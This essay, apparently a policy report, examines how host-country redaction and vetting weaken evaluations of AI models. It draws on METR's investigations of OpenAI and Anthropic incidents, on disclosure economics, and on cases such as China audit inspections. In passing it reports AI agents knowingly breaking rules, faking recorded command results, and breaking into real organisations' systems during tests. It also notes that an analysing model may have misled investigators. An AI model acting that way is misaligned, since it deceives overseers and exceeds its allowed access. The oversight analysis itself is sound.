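OpenAI held drafts for a total of about ten days over the four rounds that ended with feedback or redactions. That is close to the time the chemical weapons rules allow for objections after a challenge inspection, and much longer than the 48 hours allowed under the Test-Ban Treaty. OpenAI read the METR investigators' report several times and drew on their work for its own report, but the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

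The investigators gained more from their right to describe the gaps in their evidence than from any other term, because a host that knows a gap will be published has a reason to fill it. After the first visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. In their second draft, they warned that this set probably contained only a minority of the agents' activity in the attack. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger sample, found that the set contained roughly 30 per cent of the activity, and invited the team back to examine a fuller set. By the end, METR believed that it had a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board.

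### Thirty excerpts and two kinds of bracket

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version contained more than 100 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. METR put paraphrased excerpts in curly brackets so that readers would not mistake them for the agents' own words. Where it was unsure what part of an excerpt meant, it put that part in angle brackets.

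A paraphrase reports what an agent decided but hides the exact wording, from which a competitor might learn something about the model's training. The exact wording matters most for judging what the agent knew. If an agent wrote that its actions were out of bounds and carried on, readers will want to see whether it was certain or guessing, but with a paraphrase they have to rely on METR's interpretation. The brackets at least show them which passages are paraphrased.

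The harm from a cap on excerpts depends on who picks them. Suppose there are 100 excerpts and ten of them show an agent knowingly breaking a rule. An evaluator picking 30 could include all ten, and a host could leave them all out. A random draw of 30 would miss all ten only about 2 per cent of the time. B's experts should be able to accept a cap on quotations from the transcripts if they choose the quotations.

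OpenAI also removed some smaller details, including certain figures about the length of the transcripts and some context on how it had trained and used the internal model. METR had to replace part of one agent's name with "[big]", from which readers can presumably infer that the missing part referred to something large. This replacement leaks a little information, as A's deletion of the guess about the design did.

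METR estimated how much of the agents' activity was missing from its transcripts because the agents' virtual computers had reset and wiped recent records. One calculation gave 7.5 per cent, but METR considered this too high and settled on 3 to 4 per cent. OpenAI redacted both the method for estimating how long each reset lasted and METR's reasons for lowering the figure, so readers cannot check why it fell by about half. METR also traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and got consistent results, so the redaction does little harm here. If a treaty had set a limit of 5 per cent, however, whether the figure fell within it would have depended on the redacted reasons.

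### How to read a redaction statement

The first page of the OpenAI investigation has a redaction statement, in which the evaluator judges whether anything removed mattered to its conclusions. According to the statement, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions", except where the report notes otherwise. The statement comes at the end of a procedure, and METR's explanation of its terms implies three possible outcomes for a deleted passage.

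If METR considers a redacted passage unimportant, it can be removed without a note. If the passage is important, METR and the company try to agree on a description of what is missing, which goes into the text at that point. If they can't agree, METR says in the statement that something important is missing.

A company would rather not have that last kind of statement on the first page, so it has a reason to agree on wording earlier. METR has this influence even though it has no power to publish secrets. A and B could easily copy this practice, because it needs no neutral umpire and has no downside for A as long as A's redactions are harmless.

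The redaction statement has only two forms, clean or qualified, so it gives readers at most one bit of information about the redactions. METR also decides what counts as important, and in the *Frontier Risk Report* it acknowledged that it had not qualified the statement over some lost details. Most importantly, the statement covers only what the host removed from the text. OpenAI chose the dates and questions, which determined what the investigators could look for. If the most alarming events had taken place on 14 July, outside those dates, the statement would be just as clean. METR describes the limits of the scope at length elsewhere in the report.

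### The argument over independence

Some readers rejected the word "independent" in the report's title, arguing that no other industry would use it for an investigation in which the company under examination could delete passages, set the dates and approve the questions. The investigators also knew that OpenAI could end the arrangement, stop the free credits or invite nobody after the next incident. Critics also objected to the team's size and its lack of access to the main model. One said that OpenAI should offer what the US National Transportation Safety Board gets when it investigates a plane crash, and that otherwise lawmakers should consider forcing companies to accept investigators after serious incidents.

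Others answered that the company had let the investigators return twice for more data, and that the public knew far more than it would have learned from OpenAI's own account.

METR had anticipated much of this in a footnote. It said that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These considerations affected its judgement calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but METR stands by its substantive claims and conclusions about the questions within scope. It had written much the same about the four-company report in May.

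The critics have a weaker case about deletions than about scope. The report contains much that is unflattering to OpenAI, including clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts that agents had faked the recorded results of their own commands. The company could have called much of this non-public information and removed it. The narrow scope had more effect than the deletions did, since it kept the investigators from examining the breach of OpenAI's own systems and how training had produced such agents.

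OpenAI's feedback also went beyond redactions, which is a less noticed problem. OpenAI commented on the drafts, and in response METR made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Such comments can make a report more accurate, but an outsider cannot tell which changes did, and the redaction statement covers none of them. By contrast, METR had explicitly said in 2025 that Anthropic's review had not altered the tone of METR's work. An inspector under the chemical weapons treaty would instead attach the host's comments to the report so that governments could read both.

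The investigators also relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. METR says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time without AI help. If A offered B's experts its own model to summarise the transcripts, they would face the same choice, and they should ask for a model that A did not build.

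METR's other dealings offer some evidence about whether companies punish criticism. Anthropic agreed to a new, wider investigation in September 2026, about four months after METR published its unfavourable judgement of the company's February report. But this is only one company, and it had publicly called for more outside scrutiny, so a less willing host might behave differently. This example also can't show which sentences METR chose not to write.

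### The agreement with Anthropic

The September agreement concerns four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Anthropic (2026) announced that METR would get transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and could talk to employees, who would have permission to share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but any extension needs both sides' consent.

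These terms avoid the most criticised feature of the OpenAI investigation, because METR is not confined to a few weeks of records and can check whether the incidents were part of a wider pattern. It also has about nine times as many days, counting every day of the eight weeks. The permission for employees matters too, because engineers who are unsure what they may tell a visitor usually say too little.

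Anthropic announced three incidents in July after searching about 141,000 transcripts. Preparing material for METR in August led it to discover that the search had missed some transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident.

Anthropic's summary of the agreement covers access and time but does not mention who may review or redact METR's findings. Those terms will determine how much of what METR learns through its wider access reaches the public, because an evaluator who sees more confidential material also has more that the host could ask to remove.

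METR's list of posts, whose latest entry dates from 5 November 2026, includes no report on the four incidents. METR's home page that month featured an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but its title suggests a different subject, how fast AI is accelerating the company's own research. An eight-week agreement that began in September would have ended by late November unless the two sides extended it.

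### What METR's staff may not say

With wider access, METR's staff learn more secrets, and reviewers can't redact what employees remember. A had the same worry about B's four experts. METR addresses the problem with rules for its own staff, which it described publicly in February 2026.

METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers who work on a model's evaluation can see what the model writes. New employees practice handling awkward questions in a mock interview, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses. It also tells staff not to put sensitive names in calendar entries that appear on the screens outside meeting rooms, and not to bet on public prediction markets about matters where they may have inside knowledge. Staff should not confirm that METR lacks access to something either,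 because a listener could work out by elimination what it does have.

These precautions protect a company better than a promise alone would, though evaluators will still remember what they saw. METR's own systems are a separate risk. According to its list of posts, METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case. A host that redacts a report still has to consider where the evaluator keeps the unredacted draft.

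The policy also requires METR's staff to base any comment about companies on public information alone. An employee may point out that a company's published safety policy lacks a component that METR recommends. Except in METR's official communications, the employee should avoid saying that no company is close to being able to do a certain task, because that remark would draw on what the employee knows about every company's unreleased models.

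This rule applies even when officials ask the questions. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September 2026 about the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. If he followed the rule, he told senators nothing about OpenAI's models that was not already public. A non-profit can accept that because it needs the companies' trust to do its work. B sends its four experts to find out what the public does not know, and would have little reason to pay for the trip if they had to follow the same rule.

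## How much a vetted report should change a government's mind

B's four experts come home with a report that A has cleared, concluding that the model is under the limit. B's ministers had an opinion before the visit, perhaps from intelligence about A's chips or from the behaviour of A's earlier models. They now have to decide how far to revise that opinion, knowing that A could have changed the report.

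Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, gives an exact answer to anyone who can supply three numbers. The ones used here are invented:

- before the visit, B's government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the model is over the limit;
- if the model is under the limit, the test clears it 95 per cent of the time;
- if the model is over the limit, the test still clears it 20 per cent of the time.

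Here, a "dangerous" model is one over the limit and a "safe" model is one under it, though the limit is somewhat arbitrary. A "clean" report clears the model, and any other report is "adverse."

In 1,000 visits like this one, the model would be dangerous in 300, and the test would clear 60 of those. The model would be safe in the other 700, and the test would clear 665 of those. B would therefore receive 725 clean reports, of which 60, or about 8 per cent, would be wrong. A clean report should lower the government's belief that the model is dangerous from 30 per cent to about 8. An adverse report should raise it to about 87 per cent, since 240 of the 275 adverse reports would be about dangerous models.

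The general formula uses odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

odds after the report = odds before × (chance of this report if the model is dangerous ÷ chance of this report if it is safe)

Here the odds before the visit are 30 to 70, or 0.43. The fraction in brackets, called the likelihood ratio, is 0.20 ÷ 0.95, or 0.21. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.09, which is again a probability of about 8 per cent. The likelihood ratio measures how strong a report is as evidence. If it equals 1, the report is equally likely whether the model is dangerous or safe, and B should not change its mind.

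The same formula shows how much information is lost when a score is reduced to a green light. Suppose that A's model is either a safe one that succeeds in 30 per cent of its attempts or a dangerous one that succeeds in 60 per cent, and that the light is green if it succeeds in fewer than five attempts out of ten. A green light should then lower the ministers' belief that the model is dangerous to about 8 per cent. If they also knew the score, their belief should fall to 6 per cent for a score of 3 and to well under 1 per cent for a score of 0, but only to 19 per cent for a score of 4. If A insists on releasing only the light, ministers who would worry at 19 per cent but not at 6 cannot tell which figure applies.

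### When the host can change the result

The calculation so far assumes that B's government receives the experts' own conclusions. Now suppose that A can turn half of all adverse reports into clean ones, for instance by arguing over wording until the experts change "the model is over the limit" to "results were mixed, with no clear breach". Of the 240 adverse reports about dangerous models, 120 now arrive clean, as do about 18 of the 35 adverse reports about safe models. B receives about 863 clean reports, 180 of them wrong, so a clean report lowers its belief that the model is dangerous only to 21 per cent.

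| Adverse reports that A turns into clean ones | B's belief after a clean report |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| One in four | 15% |
| Half | 21% |
| Three in four | 26% |
| All | 30% |

In the bottom row, B learns nothing from the visit, because every report is clean whatever the experts found. Going from no interference to one changed adverse report in four raises the risk that remains after a clean report by nearly seven points, while going from three in four to all of them raises it by about four. A government that would stay in a treaty only if the risk were below 15 per cent could not rely on a clean report from a host that changed even a quarter of the adverse ones.

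B will seldom know how often A interferes, but it needs only an average. If B thinks A is as likely to change every report as to change none, it should treat a clean report as it would if A changed half of all reports. This works only if a host with a dangerous model is no more inclined to interfere than one with a safe model, which is a generous assumption.

A host's right to approve conclusions weakens favourable reports as evidence, but not the adverse reports that reach the government. If the host changes half of the adverse reports to favourable ones at random, 87 per cent of the remaining adverse reports are still about dangerous models.

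### A gap that everyone can see

The calculation changes if A can't alter a conclusion but can black out passages, and the report shows where it did so, because B can then treat the redactions as evidence too.

Suppose B thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that A's model is dangerous. A has an honest reason to redact something in 30 per cent of visits, whether the model is safe or dangerous. If the model is dangerous, A also redacts in 60 per cent of the remaining visits to hide the danger. In 1,000 such visits, 300 would involve dangerous models, and A would redact 90 of those reports for honest reasons and 126 to hide the danger, 216 in all. A would also redact 210 of the 700 reports on safe models. Dangerous models account for 216 of the 426 redacted reports, so a redaction should raise B's belief from 30 per cent to about 51.

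If the grounds for review are instead so broad that an honest host redacts something in 80 per cent of visits, dangerous models produce 240 honest redactions and 36 dishonest ones, and safe models produce 560. A redaction then raises the government's belief that the model is dangerous only to about 33 per cent, so dishonest hosts can hide among the honest ones.

| How often an honest host redacts | Belief after a redacted report | Belief after an unredacted report | Share of reports without redactions |
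|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 15% | 78% |
| 30% | 51% | 15% | 57% |
| 80% | 33% | 15% | 16% |

An unredacted report is equally strong evidence in every row, because a host with a dangerous model is always 60 per cent less likely to let one through than a host with a safe model. Broad grounds for redaction make such reports rare, so B might have to send its experts six times to get one.

Broad grounds for redaction also hurt a host with a safe model. If the honest redaction rate is 5 per cent, B's average belief that a safe model is dangerous is about 18 per cent. If the rate is 80 per cent, that belief is about 29 per cent, barely lower than without a visit. For a dangerous model, B's average belief falls from 58 to 32 per cent as the rate rises. If A knows that its model is safe, it should therefore want narrow grounds, at least before it considers the harm from the extra disclosures.

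These figures are calculated as if the redaction were B's only evidence. In practice, B also reads the rest of the report, and an evaluator who has seen the deleted passage may state whether it mattered, as METR does in its redaction statements.

B also can't work out the honest rate just by counting redacted reports. If A redacts 43 per cent of reports over many visits, the second row of the table would explain that rate, but so would an entirely honest host that needed to redact that often. To tell which explanation is right, B needs to know why A made some of the deletions.

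### Why silence should look like bad news

The 60 per cent in this calculation is an assumption about how often a host would hide a danger. Economists have studied what a host would choose if it knew the other side was suspicious, and in the simplest case their answer is surprisingly encouraging.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with boxes of apples. Each box holds between 0 and 100 apples, the seller knows how many, and the law forbids lying. The seller may still leave the label blank, or write "at least three apples". Grossman showed that a rational buyer will assume that a blank box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by mentioning them. The buyer will also assume that a box marked "at least six" holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. The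 seller foresees this and labels every box with the exact number.

The same reasoning applies to A's score. Suppose that A may release or withhold the number of successes out of ten, and that every score is equally likely. If B assumed that a withheld score was about 5, the average, A would release any score below 5 to look safer. The withheld scores would then run from 5 to 10 and average 7.5, so A would also release a 5, 6 or 7. After two more rounds, A would gain by releasing any score except 10, so B could treat a withheld score as a 10. Economists call this process unravelling.

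In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached a similar result for a salesman with several pieces of data about his product, each of which he may report or conceal but not misreport. The buyer's best response is to assume that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable information, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". He suggested that the same kind of model could describe a company trying to influence its regulator, which is closer to A's position than the apples. But he required that reporting cost nothing and that the buyer be able to detect that the salesman has withheld something.

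If the theory held for A and B, the two governments could stop arguing about grounds for review. A could redact anything, but B would assume the worst about every redaction, so A would soon redact only proof that its model was dangerous.

### Innocent silence

Unravelling fails when some of those who stay silent aren't hiding bad news. Dye (1985) showed this for company managers in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. In his model, a manager may have learned nothing about the company's prospects, and shareholders can't tell whether a silent manager knows nothing or is hiding bad news. Managers with good news announce it, and those with bad news stay silent and pass for ignorant.

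The apple example shows how large the effect is. Suppose half of the sellers received their boxes already sealed and don't know how many apples are inside. If buyers valued a blank box at 50 apples, every informed seller with fewer than 50 would leave the label blank. The blank boxes would then come from the uninformed half of sellers, who average 50 apples, and from the quarter who know they have fewer than 50 and average 25. Together, these boxes average about 42 apples. Buyers would lower their estimate to 42, informed sellers with 42 to 50 apples would start labeling their boxes, and the estimate would settle at about 41. Informed sellers with fewer than 41 apples would continue to leave their labels blank.

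If q is the share of sellers who don't know, the value of a blank box settles at:

100 × √q ÷ (1 + √q)

If q is 10 per cent, the figure is about 24 apples, so one ignorant seller in ten is enough to let informed sellers with that many or fewer hide how many they have. If q is 80 per cent, it is 47, just below the 50 an unsuspecting buyer would pay for.

An honest redaction has the same effect as a sealed box, because in both cases the reader can't tell whether a gap is innocent or hides something damaging. Each additional honest reason for a gap makes the dishonest ones less suspicious. The drop from 51 per cent to 33 follows the same logic, except that sellers in Dye's model choose how much to hide, while the Bayesian example fixed it at 60 per cent. A host that could choose would probably hide more as the grounds for review grew broader, since it would run less risk of suspicion.

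### Two governments instead of a shop

Sellers and buyers differ from A and B in several ways, and most of the differences make the sceptical reading less reliable.

Grossman limited his argument to claims that somebody can easily check afterwards, such as a count of apples or the weight of a diamond, and contrasted them with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". The score of 3 out of 10 is easy to check because B's experts watched the attempts. The claim that A has no stronger version of the model in another building is more like the doctor's. A has no easy way to prove it, so B can't infer anything from A's failure to do so.

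Grossman proposed warranties for claims that nobody can check. A car dealer who can't describe how well a car is built can promise to pay if it breaks down, and buyers will distrust a dealer who offers less than full cover. Similarly, A could promise to compensate B if A's model ever broke into B's networks. But a car buyer can take the dealer to court, whereas A and B would first have to agree whose model had broken in, and even then no court could make A pay.

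Speaking also has to be harmless to the speaker, and for A it is not. Dye was writing about information such as a forecast of annual earnings, whose release would move the share price without changing what the company later earns. Releasing proprietary information damages the business itself, and he thought the reasons companies rarely do so were obvious. The passage that would explain A's seven failures may also describe a training trick, and an honest A would rather accept some suspicion than reveal the trick. Dye's later paper, *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (1986), offers an explanation of why managers disclose only part of what they know. Even there, he assumed that managers can make announcements that others can verify, as they can with a budget, but A can't always do so.

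B cannot easily judge which deletions are honest, because the two states keep different secrets. American and Chinese secrecy laws differ, so an American official may think it odd that A's officials delete a company's own test results, while a Chinese official may think it normal. The two could reasonably make different estimates of how often an honest host would redact, and so draw different conclusions from the same redaction.

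A shopper also knows that every seller wants the box to look full, but B may not know whether A wants its model to look strong or weak. If a treaty limits the model, A has a reason to make it appear weak. But a state that wants to deter a rival, or whose companies are looking for investors, may be happy for others to think its model is very capable. If A withholds a score for that reason, the score could be low, and B would be misled as A intended if it assumed the model was very capable.

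B may also be unsure how much A knows, which *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* calls a second layer of uncertainty. The paper gives the example of Alberto Gonzales, a former US attorney general whose motives it considered still unclear some ten years later. It concludes that unravelling stops working when the listener can't tell whether a witness has the facts. B doesn't have this problem with the experts' own findings, because a marked deletion proves that there was something to delete. But B does have it with everything that A did before the visit. If A says that it never tested the model against water pumps, B can't tell whether A did run the test and disliked the result.

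Finally, a buyer who suspects that apples are missing can offer a little less money, so the seller loses money for each missing apple. B's choices are usually cruder, such as staying in the treaty or leaving. If A is confident that B will not leave at a belief of 33 per cent, A loses nothing from a redaction that raises the belief to 33 per cent and has no incentive to explain the gap. B could respond more gradually, for instance by asking for an extra visit after each unexplained redaction.

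Long-standing distrust also changes the numbers because officials in B's government will start from different beliefs. The table shows what each official should believe after reading the report if they all accept the same figures for the test and for A's behaviour.

| Belief before the visit | After a clean report that A could not change | After a clean report when A changes half of the adverse ones | After a redaction (honest rate 30%) |
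|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 6% | 21% |
| 30% | 8% | 21% | 51% |
| 80% | 46% | 71% | 91% |

A clean report from a host that can interfere lowers an official's suspicion of A only from 80 per cent to 71, so the visit hardly matters for that official. An official who starts at 10 per cent is nearly convinced before the visit. In practice the gap between the two would be even wider, because people who distrust A will also assume that it interferes more often.

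### What readers do with missing information

The theory assumes that readers are as suspicious as the evidence warrants, but laboratory experiments suggest that many people are not suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had pairs of people play a game in which a sender chose whether to disclose private information and a receiver then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, whereas the theory predicts that all senders except those with the worst information will disclose it. Many receivers did not recognise silence as a bad sign unless they got repeated feedback.

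The senders seem to have understood this. Jin and colleagues asked them what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. How much a sender withheld depended strongly on what that sender expected. In the Bayesian example, a minister who ignores a redaction keeps an estimate of 30 per cent when it should be 51. If A expects that, it may hide a danger in 90 per cent of the remaining cases instead of 60, which raises the correct estimate to 57.

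Visible redactions may provoke more suspicion than silence does. In *Classified or Coverup?*, Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues (2016) studied the crash of TWA Flight 800, a passenger jet that exploded off New York in 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators concluded that fuel-tank vapour had ignited, but a persistent conspiracy theory holds that the US Navy shot the aircraft down by accident and that the government covered it up.

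The first experiment, in 2014, had 2,524 participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Everyone read a short, balanced account of the crash and the theory. One group then read three genuine government documents that supported the official explanation. A second group read the same documents with added black boxes that looked like redactions but covered only blank space. A third group read old recipes. All of them then rated five statements, such as "The government is covering up the true cause". The researchers coded the ratings from 1 to 6, with higher numbers for more belief in a conspiracy.

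Participants could have been reacting to the lack of explanation for the boxes, so the team ran a second experiment in 2015 with 2,515 new participants. This time, the team told those who saw the boxes that the government had made the redactions to protect aviation safety and national security.

| | Recipes | Documents without boxes | Documents with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, average belief | 2.60 | 2.32 | 2.52 |
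| 2014, share who leaned towards the conspiracy theory | 26% | 18% | 24% |
| 2015 (reason given), average belief | 2.64 | 2.35 | 2.50 |
| 2015 (reason given), share who leaned towards the conspiracy theory | 29% | 20% | 24% |

In 2014 the plain documents lowered belief in the conspiracy, but with the boxes added, the researchers could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. In 2015, when participants were given a reason for the boxes, the boxes cancelled about half of the effect. A stated reason might help, but the two experiments used different people more than a year apart, and the researchers did not randomly assign who got a reason. People prone to conspiracy theories did not react more strongly to the boxes than others, although the researchers had predicted that they would.

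Nyhan and colleagues can't say whether their participants were too suspicious or suspicious enough. The boxes hid nothing, but the participants couldn't know that, and by Bayes' rule anyone who thinks governments sometimes hide wrongdoing should suspect it more when they see a box. Jin and colleagues could make that judgement because their game had a right answer. The two results are compatible if people notice marked gaps but overlook unmarked ones. If B's officials behave the same way, they would worry about a blacked-out line and pay too little attention to the questions that A kept out of the visit altogether.

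These participants were very different from officials in a foreign ministry. They were individuals with little at stake, and in 2014 they spent less than five minutes on average with the documents. They were also reading about an old accident, and mostly about their own government. B would have analysts whose job is to ask what is missing, and satellite pictures and intercepted messages to compare with the report. Unless the agreement forbids it, B's officials can also ask the four experts what the black box covered.

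Receivers in the laboratory became more sceptical with repeated feedback. Governments may do worse in this respect because they hardly ever get any. B learns whether a redaction hid a danger only if A later publishes the passage, somebody leaks it, or the model causes serious harm. With a few visits a year, B's officials could spend their whole careers without finding out whether they had been too trusting.

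The evidence applies better to the members of parliament, journalists and voters to whom ministers have to explain themselves, and who would see only the redacted text. Nyhan and colleagues expected news stories about redactions to provoke a stronger reaction than the documents themselves, but did not test this. Nyhan (2016) pointed to the "28 pages" that the US government withheld from an official report on the attacks of 11 September 2001. The decision fuelled a long controversy over claims that the government was suppressing evidence of Saudi complicity. B's ministers could be satisfied that A's deletions were harmless and still be unable to persuade anyone else.

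## How governments have treated findings vetted by a foreign host

Governments have already had to decide how much to trust findings from sites another state controlled. Three well-documented cases concern audit papers in China, the origins of COVID-19 and a military site in Iran. No government appears to have published findings from a test inside a rival state's AI laboratory, so the nearest current example is the British government's testing of American companies' models.

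### Chinese audit papers

About 200 China-based companies, together worth between $1 trillion and $2 trillion, had shares trading in the United States in 2022. These figures come from *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations*, a fact sheet from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets. Investors rely on the accounting firms that audit these companies. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of auditors, checks those firms by reading their work papers, the files in which auditors record what they examined and concluded. In this dispute, the Chinese authorities were the host and the PCAOB was the evaluator.

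Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* recounts that in December 2021 the PCAOB reported that Chinese authorities insisted on reviewing work papers before its inspectors could see them. This was stricter than most host review, which takes place after evaluators have seen the evidence, because the inspectors might never have learned that a page was missing. The PCAOB also complained that China would allow access only under a cooperative agreement, while taking positions that kept the two sides from finalising or fully carrying out such an agreement.

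The Chinese authorities' worry was understandable, because an auditor of a large state-owned company may have seen documents that Chinese law treats as secret, and nobody can retrieve a copy once it reaches Washington. But an inspector who reads only what the host has selected can't judge whether an audit was sound, because the host has the most reason to remove the most damaging pages.

The deadlock ended after Congress put a price on refusal. Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020, American exchanges had to stop trading a company's shares if the PCAOB could not completely inspect its auditor for three years in a row, a period Congress later cut to two. The PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and Ministry of Finance on 26 August 2022. By the American account, its main terms were:

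- the PCAOB alone chooses which firms and audits to inspect;
- its inspectors see complete work papers, and the SEC's *Statement of Protocol* adds that "redactions are not permitted";
- for a limited set of "Restricted Data", including information that identifies individuals, inspectors may only look at the papers, an arrangement that the PCAOB had already used in other countries;
- the PCAOB may keep the information it needs and interview anyone who worked on the audits.

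China gave up control over what the inspectors could read. It could still limit what they took away, but only for a narrow category of information that inspectors of accounts seldom need to take with them.

China's securities regulator described the agreement with a different emphasis, saying that the PCAOB would obtain the papers through Chinese regulators, who would also take part in interviews (Jones Day, *US and Chinese Regulators Sign Agreement on Access to Audit Materials*, 2022). Both accounts could be accurate, since papers can pass through officials and still arrive complete. But under the Chinese version, the host learns which files interest the inspectors and hears what its accountants tell them. Accountants may also speak less freely with an official in the room.

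The parties had published only summaries of the agreement, as the American law firm Davis Polk pointed out, so nobody outside the two governments could settle the matter by reading it. The PCAOB therefore tested the agreement that autumn by deliberately choosing some audits of the kinds that China had previously refused to open, including those of large state-owned enterprises and companies in sensitive industries. Neither the Chinese authorities nor the accounting firms influenced the choice or knew of it in advance, according to the PCAOB, and the inspectors saw the papers without redactions.

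In December 2022 the PCAOB announced that it had secured complete access for the first time, and it withdrew its earlier finding against China. The PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* attributes its leverage to the 2020 law. The SEC chair was more guarded, saying in a statement published by CCH (2022) that China had complied "at least in 2022".

In May 2023 the PCAOB published its inspection reports on KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PwC in Hong Kong. In seven of the eight audits it examined, it found deficiencies so serious that the auditor had lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion. A host country that could delete passages from the reports would have had good reason to remove those findings.

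American confidence has since weakened, although the agreement is still in place. In February 2026 the SEC's new chair, Paul Atkins, told senators that the PCAOB's incoming members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement, according to Roland's *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (2026). He wanted to know whether the access was robust. In October the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China. He watched inspections in Shanghai and met the head of the securities regulator and a vice minister of finance in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reported that the American side said it would not lower its standards and that cooperation still depended on complete access.

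### The origins of COVID-19

In January 2021 international experts arrived in Wuhan, the Chinese city where doctors had identified the first cases of COVID-19. The World Health Organization (WHO) had convened a joint study with 17 Chinese and 17 international members. Chinese scientists had done much of the groundwork before the visitors arrived, and the two groups wrote the report together.

The host didn't need a right of redaction because it held the hospital records and its own scientists had co-written the paper. They could argue over every sentence before the final draft, and unlike redactions, any changes they negotiated would not be visible to readers.

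The main difficulty was access to data. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member of the team, said in February that the visitors had asked for the individual records of 174 patients who fell ill in December 2019 and had received only a summary. Outbreak investigators normally work from anonymised individual records, which show what interviewers asked each patient and how the patient replied. A summary might give the number of patients who had been to a particular market, but an epidemiologist would also want to know whether interviewers had asked the others about other markets, and couldn't learn that from the total. Patient privacy could explain why a host would withhold the original files, but not why it would withhold anonymised ones.

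The report, published on 30 March 2021, concluded that the virus had most likely reached people from bats through another animal, and that a laboratory accident was "extremely unlikely". Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international side, later told a Danish television documentary that his Chinese counterparts had at first wanted no mention of the laboratory hypothesis. He said they eventually accepted a mention on condition that the report did not recommend any specific studies to pursue the hypothesis.

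The phrase may still have reflected the visitors' honest opinion, and nothing Ben Embarek said proves the conclusion wrong. But readers can't tell what the phrase would have been without the bargain. If the two sides would have agreed on similar words whether the evidence was strong or weak, readers should give the phrase little weight.

Fourteen governments issued a joint statement on the day the WHO-convened study of COVID-19's origins was published. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement on the WHO-Convened COVID-19 Origins Study* (2021) lists the signatories as the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel, Norway and six members of the European Union. They supported the WHO's work but complained that the study had started late and had "lacked access to complete, original data and samples", as quoted in Reuters' *U.S., 13 countries concerned WHO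 COVID-19 origin study was delayed, lacked access*. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, had already said that investigators had not received all the data. China replied that its critics were politicising the issue, according to DW's *COVID* (2021).

China's complaint had some merit. Most of the signatories were American allies, and several were already at odds with Beijing. The European Union as a whole regretted the same gaps in the data but called the report a helpful first step. Governments that distrusted China more seem to have reacted more strongly to the same document. Still, the 14 objected to how the team had obtained its evidence and didn't propose a rival theory of the virus's origin. The director-general, who depended on China's cooperation for any further study, had made the same objection.

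The reaction changed little. In July 2021 the WHO proposed a second phase that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan, and China rejected it. The WHO then set up a standing advisory group on the origins of new diseases. In June 2025 the group reported that China had still not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, detailed information about animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about work in the city's laboratories, despite the WHO's requests. The WHO can ask its members for such data but has no practical way to penalize them for refusing.

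### Swabs from Parchin

Iran had far more control over the evidence at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, because its own staff collected the samples. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, suspected that Iran had tested parts of a nuclear bomb there. According to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), member states had supplied information that Iran installed a large cylinder at the site in 2000 and then built a building around it. The cylinder matched the design of a chamber that could contain an explosion of up to 70 kilograms of high explosive, enough for experiments on how the core of a bomb compresses. Iran denied ever having sought a nuclear weapon.

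The IAEA first asked to visit the site in February 2012. Over the next three and a half years, satellite pictures showed Iran covering the main building, altering its outer walls and replacing part of its roof. Large amounts of liquid ran out of the building. Iran also demolished five other buildings or structures and scraped the ground over a wide area. It had the site to itself for years before anyone took a sample.

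In July 2015, as Iran and six world powers concluded their nuclear deal, Iran and the IAEA signed a separate, confidential arrangement on Parchin. Officials let a reporter copy out the draft, which appeared as the Associated Press' *Text of draft agreement between IAEA, Iran* (2015), and two of them said that it did not differ from the final version. It had the following steps:

1. Iran gives the IAEA photographs and videos of places that both sides agree on, "taking into account military concerns".
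2. Iran provides seven environmental samples from inside the building, and others from two points outside the Parchin complex.
3. The IAEA makes sure that the material is authentic. Iran uses its own authenticated equipment, built to the IAEA's specifications, while the IAEA supplies the containers and seals.
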